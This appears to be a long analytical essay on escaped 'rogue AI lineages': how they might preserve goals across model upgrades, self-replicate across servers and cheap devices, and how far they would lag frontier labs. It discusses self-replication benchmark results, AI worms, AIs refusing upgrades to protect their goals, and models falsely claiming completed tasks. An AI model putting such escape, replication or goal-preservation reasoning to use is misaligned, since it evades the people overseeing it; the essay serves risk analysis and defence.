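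Fine-tuning could put the goal into the new weights. The old model would write a few thousand examples of how it would act in different situations, and the lineage could afford to train the new model on them by using LoRA. The new model would then behave like the old one in situations resembling the examples. Nobody could be sure how it would behave in other situations, and the old model might not be able to describe its own goals accurately.

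### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The new copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. In other experiments, a tendency to give harmful answers passed through filtered numbers in the same way.

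The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of training to reduce that difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

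Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change and normally moves towards it, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher did, the same text pushes its weights in a direction with no particular connection to Δ.

Switching from GPT-5 to Kimi would therefore cut off the hidden route, and the old model could pass on only what its examples showed. The route might stay open if the newer model shared a base with the old one, as successive releases from one company sometimes do. Even then, the copying would be indiscriminate, so a lineage might pass on faults it had never noticed along with the goals it wanted to keep.

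### Would a rogue AI want a successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI might have good reasons to refuse an upgrade. People worry that a more capable AI with different goals could take control of the resources they need. An AI considering a more capable successor faces the same danger. Unless it knows how to make the successor share its goals, it may create a stronger rival. An AI that understands this would rather stay as it is, even if it could improve itself easily.

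If Salib is right, the lineages with the firmest goals would keep their old weights even if they could download better models, so they would fall another month behind the frontier every month.

His argument depends partly on the order in which AIs gain certain abilities. An AI that can download a newer model but doesn't think about the risk will switch. One that sees the risk but can't control the outcome will hesitate, and one that has learned to align a successor will go ahead. Current models write code for training newer models when developers ask them to, so either they don't weigh the risk or they don't have goals that would make it matter.

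An AI might also find alignment easier than people do, because it can experiment on copies of itself, changing the weights slightly and comparing the result with the original before going further. People can't do anything comparable with their own minds. But this reply works best for fine-tuning, which preserves most of the old weights. A downloaded model comes from strangers who trained it for their own purposes, so Salib's objection is strongest against switching to downloaded models, the method that would do most to limit the lag.

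Another objection is that refusing to switch may be more dangerous than switching. Copies with outdated weights face better defended targets and stronger competitors, so an AI might prefer a successor that shares most of its goals to a slow decline in which it achieves none of them. People make a similar bet when they build powerful AI because they expect a rival to build it if they don't. Selection could have the same effect without any AI weighing this tradeoff. If some copies switch and others refuse, those that switch may take over the available machines. The goals that spread would then be those that survive a change of model, or that new models already have.

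A cautious lineage could keep its old model in charge and use newer ones as tools. The old model would set the tasks, read the results and control the money and the machines. This should work where results are easy to check, such as code that has to pass a test. On harder work, the old model would have to rely on answers that it couldn't have produced and might not be able to judge. People face the same difficulty when they supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

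## What happens to the gap if AI research is automated, or if the incumbents slow down?

How far a rogue lineage falls behind depends on how fast both it and the incumbents improve. Frontier models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since late 2024. That rate could rise sharply if AI systems take over AI research, or drop to zero if the incumbents pause training.

### How better models speed up research

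AI models now help to find better training methods. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. A better method produces a better model, which helps to find the next method sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

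The feedback loop in automated AI research weakens as easy discoveries run out and each new method takes more effort. It also needs experiments, because researchers usually test a training method by training a model with it. Even a company with a million automated researchers would have to wait for available chips to run those experiments.

Extra thought can replace some experiments. A careful researcher might settle a question with one test instead of ten, or learn enough from small, cheap models. Economists measure how easily researchers and computing power replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one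 limits the work.

A standard formula combines computing power K and research labour L into research effort R:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and the halves give both inputs equal weight. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if labour grows and the computing power for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
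|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, adding AI researchers could never more than double the research effort. If it is 2.58, a thousand times the labour would multiply research effort by 330.

### Two estimates that disagree

The highest and lowest elasticities in the table both come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and computing costs for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power per employee rose steeply as computing became cheaper relative to wages, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

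But frontier models grew much larger over those years, so a realistic experiment also needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

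If the elasticity is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find that better software alone could set off an explosion in AI progress, provided new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement in methods to make further improvements so much easier that human researchers alone could have started it. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

The data don't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If that ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong. Calculating the price of computing power a different way also lowers the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

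Other work doesn't resolve the question. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 in its main model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress, but does not model this.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by asking how much each ECI point adds to research effort, whatever the reason. They estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and assume that a tenfold improvement in methods adds the same number. They also assume that, over time, a given percentage increase in research effort improves methods by the same percentage. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

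Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

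A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent per point, a method that makes training 10 per cent more efficient raises research effort by about 5.5 per cent. That extra effort eventually produces another 5.5 per cent improvement, which leads to one of about 3 per cent, and so on. The original 10 per cent grows to about 24 per cent before the effect dies out.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on methods improving threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' fourfold figure would be enough to pass it. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold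 in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's own figures, reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, show that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

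These shares don't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Work can also pile up at the steps humans still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking Claude's code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic's August Risk Report says that AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Doubling research speed over the same 16 points would be a gain of about 4 per cent per point, below both thresholds. METR's later finding that Anthropic's ECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because scores also rise when a company spends more on training.

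### Why the gap might widen

Dario Amodei has argued that because AI can help build smarter AI, the United States could turn a temporary lead over China into "a durable advantage". An incumbent's lead over a rogue lineage could last for the same reason. The lineage could use the same model to do research, but it would need chips to run both the model and its experiments.

Suppose a lineage has 53 H100s, as in the earlier example of a million-dollar training run, and needs 30 of them to run one installation of its model. That leaves 23 chips for experiments. The installation could serve several agents at once, but nowhere near the 30,000 agents at Anthropic, which also has far more chips for testing their ideas.

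This disadvantage remains however high the elasticity of substitution is, because dividing both labour and computing power by 1,000 in the formula above always divides research effort by 1,000. A lineage's progress might slow by less than that if large numbers of researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. But if a thousandfold difference in effort produced only a 32-fold difference in the rate of discovery, for instance, the lineage would still take 32 years to find what an incumbent finds in one.

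A rogue lineage could read about the incumbents' discoveries if they published them. Secrecy would hurt the lineage more if research were automated, because the incumbents would have more discoveries to withhold. If the incumbents' training runs grow fivefold a year and everyone's methods improve threefold, the ratio of the frontier's effective compute to that of a lineage with a fixed budget grows fivefold a year. If automation makes the incumbents' methods improve ninefold and they publish only a threefold gain, the ratio grows fifteenfold a year.

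If incumbents also kept their best models private, their research would benefit immediately from each new model, while outsiders would have nothing new to distil.

If the gap widens, it may widen more for some skills than for others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI research agents do best where a program can check the result, so the frontier could improve quickly in programming and mathematics but little in work that is harder to check. A lineage might then fall years behind at programming but only months behind at negotiation.

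Progress could also come in spurts. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of computation, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other stage. Some methods can also yield only limited gains. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its speed on that chip. A lineage would fall behind quickly during such a spurt, but might recover afterwards if the new methods became public.

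### Why the gap might close

The same loop could help a follower that gets hold of the newest model. Suppose a company trains GPT-6, which helps to build GPT-7, which helps to build GPT-8. Somebody who steals GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9 without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. The theft helps a follower more when more of the company's research ability is in the model itself.

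This argument is strong for a rival company but much weaker for a rogue lineage. Suppose each model generation costs $10 billion. A thief saves $20 billion on GPT-7 and GPT-8, but GPT-9 still costs $10 billion. A rival with that much to spend can catch up with the original company, but a lineage with $10 million can't, even though it has the same model and the same savings. The original company also has GPT-8 to help it build GPT-9.

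The lineage would do better if GPT-8 could find ways to train strong models with little computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that past gains came mostly from methods that work best in large training runs, which might mean that small runs offer few savings. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found such methods because their companies kept building larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. A lineage short of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

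Experiments on small models also take little computing power, so a lineage could run many of them. If progress depends on how many experiments one can run near the size of one's own model, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a lineage with a thousandth of an incumbent's computing power can test as many ideas, provided its models are also a thousandth of the size. It would still have far fewer researchers, and the methods it finds for small models may not work for large ones.

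Researchers have found a lot to improve even at that scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, The Decoder reports. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, worth around $840,000 at METR's assumed wage. If an AI could do this work, a modest lineage could carry out this kind of research.

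AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the speedrun, including when METR set six models to work on an already highly optimised version of the code with budgets of up to $10,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples. A robot can quickly pick the apples within its reach, but more time won't help it reach higher ones. Incumbents with newer models will usually be able to make harder discoveries than a lineage can. However, if a company keeps easy discoveries secret, a lineage's older model may be able to rediscover them.

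Using published discoveries takes less ability than making new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. A lineage could probably turn published methods into working code without human help, so it would benefit from them sooner. It would still need computing power to use those methods on a model of useful size.

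### What the scenarios assume

Several works of fiction describe what an escaped AI would do next. Their assumptions about the gap are easy to compare because each story needs a source for the AI's next improvement, though the stories are not evidence that any of it would happen.

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the AI, called U3, improves mainly inside the company that built it. Copies escape unnoticed and cooperate with the U3 that still works there, so they don't need a large data centre of their own. The scenario removes the gap by assuming that the company remains unaware, that its newer models share the escaped copies' goals, and that those models can reach the outside. If any of these assumptions fails, the escaped copies are in the same position as an ordinary lineage.

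In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, the improvement happens outside the labs. An AI called Clippy seizes a billion devices and trains a much stronger successor on them. The story assumes that there is a very efficient way to train across scattered machines with slow connections, and that nobody can stop the training in time.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by former OpenAI researchers and others about AI that automates its own development. In an alternative version, the early rogue AIs are much weaker. They begin to spread in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. They can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better scaffolds, and remain well behind the leading companies. When a much stronger model leaks in 2027, it quickly replaces most of the existing population. The rogue population keeps pace by switching to a newer model that it had no part in training.

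Later in the same story, a far more capable AI escapes and may develop its successor outside the company with only a short delay. So the gap matters less if an AI becomes good enough at research, but that assumption is disputed. The scenario's dates have already proved wrong, since nobody has observed a rogue population near this scale in 2026.

*AI and Leviathan* assumes that shortages of data and computing power delay superintelligence until well after the first human-level AI, around 2029. It describes several weak agents leaking onto the internet and causing trouble, but doesn't make them the source of the next advance. *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* leaves open whether a rogue AI would fall behind. Its escaped AI makes demands of the US president and may want more computing power to improve itself, but the story ends before any such improvement.

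The main difference between these stories is how much computing power AI research needs. The outcome therefore depends more on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu left unresolved than on any detail of the escapes.

### When the incumbents stop training

Incumbents could also narrow the gap by slowing down. OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its own defences (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

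The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models internally, so it could not use them for research during the pause. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 0.4 points in 11 days. A lineage could have closed the gap by at most that much if every other company had stopped too, and there is no sign that they did.

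A longer pause by all the incumbents would matter more. Suppose the frontier gains g points a month, the lineage gains h, and the gap is G points when a pause of m months begins. At the end of the pause, the gap is G − hm. Without the pause, it would have been G + (g − h)m, which is gm points larger regardless of how fast the lineage improves. At the frontier's current rate, a six-month pause would make a difference of 7 points. If automated research had doubled that rate, the difference would be 14 points.

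The table applies this to a six-month pause by the incumbents alone, while open-weight developers and published methods advance as before. It uses the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI's 8-point average for open-weight models, and Cunningham and colleagues' conversion of training compute into points.

| Lineage | Gap at the start (points) | After a six-month pause | After six months without a pause |
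|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an unchanged copy of GPT-5 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Always runs the best open-weight model | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Trains from scratch with a thousandth of the frontier's compute | 45 | 41 | 48 |

If the incumbents pause, the gap between the unchanged copy and the frontier stops growing but does not shrink. The lineage that trains from scratch gains a little, but at that rate it would need a pause of more than six years to catch up, and until then it would do better to run downloaded weights. The lineage that downloads its models comes close to the frontier within six months.

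Even that may be optimistic, because open-weight developers learn partly from the incumbents' models and methods. As they narrowed the gap during a pause, they would have less to copy and would have to discover more themselves. They might not catch up before the pause ended, or they might overtake the incumbents if it lasted long enough.

The effect of a pause also depends largely on what the incumbents stop doing. If they suspend only large training runs, they can keep collecting chips and testing new methods on small models. Half a year of improvements at the usual rates would let them train with almost four times as much effective compute as soon as the pause ended. That would add about 9 points, so their first new model could erase the lineage's gain. A pause that also stopped research would have a more lasting effect.

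Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide, according to The Next Web. A rogue lineage would not join such an agreement, but it would lose most of its sources of improvement if open-weight developers joined. It couldn't download better models, and distillation could bring it closer to existing models but not past them. Any further gains would have to come from fine-tuning, better scaffolds and its own research on a small number of chips.

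## Does being behind make a rogue lineage harmless?

A lineage that kept downloading the best models it could run would trail the frontier by several months to a year. That lag would protect only some potential victims, because some harms require less ability than others and some targets are less well maintained.

### Moving targets and fixed ones

To do some kinds of harm, such as taking customers from the incumbents or stealing their weights, a lineage would have to beat the newest models or the people who use them. Every advance at the frontier makes that harder for a lineage that stays the same.

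Other harms require only a certain level of ability. A model that can break into a security camera last updated in 2019 will still be able to next year if the camera isn't updated, however good frontier models are by then. Writers on AI risk often give engineered pathogens as the gravest example, because the human body can't be patched like software, although vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies can raise the skill required. Fraud falls in between, because people don't become harder to deceive as fast as AI improves, but their banks can use newer models to stop suspicious payments.

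These harms depend on how the lineage compares with the defences it meets. Suppose it runs a model eight months behind the frontier and finds a small hospital whose software is missing three years of updates. The incumbents' more capable models help the hospital only if someone uses them to repair its software.

Botnets, or networks of hijacked devices, show how slowly ordinary defences can improve. In 2016, the Mirai botnet, made up largely of routers and cameras, cut many people off from Amazon, GitHub and Twitter, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* Nearly a decade later, another botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices at its peak. Large companies improved their security a great deal in those years, but attackers could still hijack millions of cheap devices.

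### When does a population of copies grow?

Crawley and Tanaka's growth model, published in October 2026, gives a way to work out when weak defences are weak enough. In Crawley and Tanaka's simpler version, the AI systems don't cooperate, so q, the chance that a single system's attempt succeeds, replaces the group's chance p(N):

τ dN/dt = N (κq − μ)

Each success adds κ new systems, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members during each attempt, so it grows when q is greater than μ/κ.

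If μ = 0.2 and κ = 2, the threshold is 0.1. If 1,000 systems each succeed with probability 0.15, they add 300 during one round of attempts and lose 200. If they succeed with probability 0.05, they add 100 and lose 200. Starting with more systems doesn't change whether the population grows or shrinks, because gains and losses are both proportional to its size.

Crawley and Tanaka hold q constant. A frozen lineage would probably see it fall as defenders fixed the weaknesses it exploits. If q starts at q₀ and halves every H months, the population begins to shrink after

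t = H log₂(q₀κ/μ)

With q₀ = 0.3 and H = 12, the population peaks after 19 months. If each attempt takes a month, it will have grown 23-fold by then, and it will return to its original size about 49 months after the start. So better defence can put a lineage into decline and still leave it years in which to do damage. If attempts took a week, with everything else unchanged, the peak would still come after 19 months, but the population would have grown several hundred thousandfold, assuming it didn't run out of machines. Switching to newer models would also raise q again.

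Defences also differ between targets. Suppose defenders fix nine systems in ten and neglect the rest, so that attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on the fixed systems and still succeed half the time on the neglected ones. A lineage that picks its targets at random succeeds 5.9 per cent of the time and shrinks. A lineage that can recognise the neglected systems succeeds half the time and grows until it has used them up. This kind of harm therefore depends more on the neglected systems than on the best-protected ones.

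### What changes if the copies cooperate

Crawley and Tanaka's main result is about systems that work on the same attempt and share what they find. If larger groups succeed more often, a small population can die out where a larger one would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in poisoned water in a group than alone.

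The chance of success for a group of N systems is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate that testers measured with a group of N_ref systems, and β describes how much extra members help. Growth requires p(N) to exceed μ/κ, so the critical population is

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 systems together. They succeed 10 per cent of the time, but must succeed 20 per cent of the time for their population to grow. With β = 0.035, doubling the group reduces its failure rate by only 2.4 per cent, yet the critical population is 463. The laboratory would conclude from its test that the systems die out, even though a group of 500 would spread.

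Having many copies could therefore make up for some of the weakness of old weights. But small changes in defence change the threshold greatly. If losses rise by a quarter, so that growth requires a 25 per cent success rate, the critical population rises from 463 to about 2,900. A lineage of 1,000 copies would then shrink instead of growing, and each attempt would become less likely to succeed as it shrank. The threshold is just as sensitive to β, and halving β raises it to about 13,400.

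The model is a toy, and nobody has measured β for this kind of task. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. The equations also assume that machines never become scarce, that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and that coordinating thousands of systems doesn't become a bottleneck. All three assumptions favour growth. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to test gradually larger groups in controlled environments, and they don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

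### What weaker models have done in tests

Several groups have measured parts of q, but only in controlled conditions. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on other machines, obtaining money or computing power, and staying in place without being shut down. The best of the seven models tested succeeded on 15 of 20 task groups, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. Models did well with clearly laid-out interfaces but poorly against identity checks and realistic protection of weights, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

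"Succeeded" here means the model had a better than even chance of completing the task at least once in ten attempts, which requires only about a 7 per cent chance per attempt. A rogue copy might not get ten attempts if its failures alert somebody. AISI says that passing every part would not prove that a model could carry out the whole process. The test is more useful for ruling replication out, though some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't attempted, or refused once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

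In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported a test of the whole sequence. A model had to break into a test machine and leave a working copy of an AI there. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The table gives the results, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Availability | Runs that left a working copy |
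|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Free download | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Free download | 0 of 25 |
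| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Free download | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Free download | 16 of 48 (33%) |

A lineage frozen on stolen GPT-5 weights would have done badly at this, while one that had downloaded the smallest Qwen model, which runs on a single GPU, would have succeeded a third of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the Qwen models, because they could hand the copying to a second agent while the closed models worked alone. The smallest Qwen model also copied itself through a chain of machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction from a person.

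The rates can't simply stand in for q in Crawley and Tanaka's equation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 took control of the target in every run, and usually failed later, while moving the weights or starting the copy. Claude's improvement therefore shows progress at installing AI models, which would matter anywhere. It reveals almost nothing about progress at breaking in, because the targets were already easy, each with one deliberate weakness and no monitoring. Air and colleagues also told the models which machine to attack, and they think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

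Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, cited by Futurism. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, because an intruder that sends 100 gigabytes across the network for every new machine would be very noticeable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who says that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos needs too much hardware to feasibly replicate this way, and that human attackers are the more immediate worry.

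O'Reilly's objection is convincing for a well-run company. It is weaker for businesses that routinely move large AI models between servers, which are also the ones with the right chips. Air and colleagues report that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, while each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, many of them much harder to notice than a 100-gigabyte transfer.

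### Cheap devices

A lineage could target far more machines if it didn't need a GPU on each one. Researchers from the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a worm, a program that spreads by itself, in which machines too weak to run a model send their queries to hijacked machines that can. The worm spread across a test network that included servers, workstations and household devices, according to CleverHans, the website of a Toronto research group. The researchers point out that defenders can't stop such a worm by taking down one central controller, a point highlighted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

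*Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, describes experiments that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. A model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic's researchers also got a 26-billion-weight model running across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, but together the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens a second.

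In another experiment, GLM-5.2 had to spread an AI through eight simulated devices with a deliberately open entry point. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and ran on a separate server while installing a much smaller model on the devices. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic therefore showed that a large model can spread a small one and that a small model can do parts of the work, but not that a small model can spread itself across cheap devices.

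Air and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model did copy itself, but the two tests used different machines. Their targets had a data-centre GPU with room for the whole model, while cheap devices have to split a model among them or use a very small one.

GLM-5.2 was not at the frontier when it passed Anthropic's test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was eight months old by then. A lineage well behind the frontier could therefore direct this kind of spread if it kept one well-equipped server, but the spread would stop if it lost that server.

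### How worrying is a slow worm?

Anthropic forecasts that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate on the ECI. Other scores on the index make the date look plausible. GLM-5.2 scores 152, and a Qwen model with 35 billion weights scored just under 145 in February 2026. If small models gain 14 points a year, as the frontier does, they would close the gap of about seven points in about six months. The forecast is weakest where it infers one particular ability from a general score. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

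Even a capable small model would be slow on such hardware. Anthropic estimates that the 26-billion-weight model, running at the speed of the TV boxes, would take 71 to 150 hours to prepare one new device. The model needs 15 boxes to run, so a group that prepared them one at a time would take 44 to 94 days to produce a second group. The network would shrink unless the average box stayed under its control for longer than that.

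Rogue agents would multiply and work at the same time, so growing from one group to two million boxes would take between 17 months and three years. That estimate uses the slower figures for the 26-billion-weight model and assumes no failures or losses. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take 6,300 years, even at the smaller model's best speed, but this exaggerates the obstacle because it counts the work of only one agent. Copies that reused what had worked on earlier boxes would be faster. Anthropic found that copies improved at the setup when they could pass notes to their successors.

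A rogue lineage would gain little computing power from all this. By Anthropic's estimate, two million such boxes could do about as much inference as 40 H100s, fewer than the 53 that a million-dollar training run would use for nine months. The boxes could hardly train anything, given their memory and connections. But a botnet can do harm without any AI, as Mirai did.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News (2026). In his view, running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He is right about what the experiments showed, and Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells closed models and the threat comes from open ones. His criticism applies less to the forecast, which is about models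 that don't exist yet. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the likelihood of AI spreading by itself is unknown but not zero.

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a study of Mirai, expects AI to change the economics of attack more than the kinds of attack. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt the program for each one. An AI that did this work would make it worthwhile to attack devices too rare to justify a person's time. Bailey also thinks even a misbehaving AI would struggle to break into well-secured devices, which again leaves the poorly secured ones as targets.

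The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects such a network could keep growing, though more slowly than some conventional malware, as long as each infected device infected enough others. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers say people should secure their systems but also prepare for replicators that are "here to stay".

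### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous ability appears first at the frontier, defenders have some time before others get it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when a frontier model first has the ability and ends when the ability is widely available, for instance in a model that anyone can download.

For a lineage that relies on downloads, the buffer is about as long as the open-weight lag, which is roughly half a year on cyber tasks, but it can be much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first closed model to leave a working copy in a third of its runs on Air and colleagues' test. A small open-weight model had done the same by 7 May, a buffer of about three months, although the agents did not work under identical conditions.

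An incumbent's lead protects other people only if someone uses the time to prepare defenses. The company has to discover that its model has a dangerous ability, by testing for it before release and probably during training. It then has to warn the people who can act on the information and give them access to the model so they can find the weaknesses it would exploit. Software makers have to fix those weaknesses, and owners have to install the fixes. For a biological threat, the equivalent work might be screening orders for dangerous genetic material and preparing vaccines.

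If testing takes a month, arranging access another, and repairs two more, and most owners then take six months to install the repairs, the whole process takes ten months. An eight-month buffer would leave many owners exposed for the last two. Those who never install the repairs remain exposed however long the buffer is. A company also wastes part of the buffer if it keeps quiet about a new ability while using the model internally.

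Better frontier models can speed up testing and repair, but they don't make anyone replace an old camera. For this part of the problem, Anthropic suggests two familiar measures that don't depend on having the strongest model. Internet providers could tell customers about an infected device and restrict its connection, as some did against Mirai. Governments could ban easily guessed default passwords, as Britain has.

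Theft can remove the extra time defenders get when a rogue lineage is behind. If a lineage starts from a company's newest unreleased weights, it has the new ability as soon as the company does, and defenders have had only as much time to prepare as the company gave them beforehand. The stolen copy may therefore be most dangerous in its first few weeks.

### Can the stronger side copy the weaker side's strategy?

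In 2019 Paul Christiano set out a more general argument, the strategy-stealing assumption, that a small rogue actor can't win in the long run. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and AIs that don't share their aims control 1 per cent, people should expect to end up with roughly 99 per cent of the influence.

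The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the same plan, and an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Christiano's assumption extends this reasoning to a world where one side has many more resources.

By this argument, the incumbents could copy anything that works for the lineage. If the lineage finds a profitable business, the incumbents can enter it with far more copies of a better model. If it finds a new way to discover software flaws, they can use the same method to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The lineage's share of resources would then stay small, or shrink as the incumbents' models improved.

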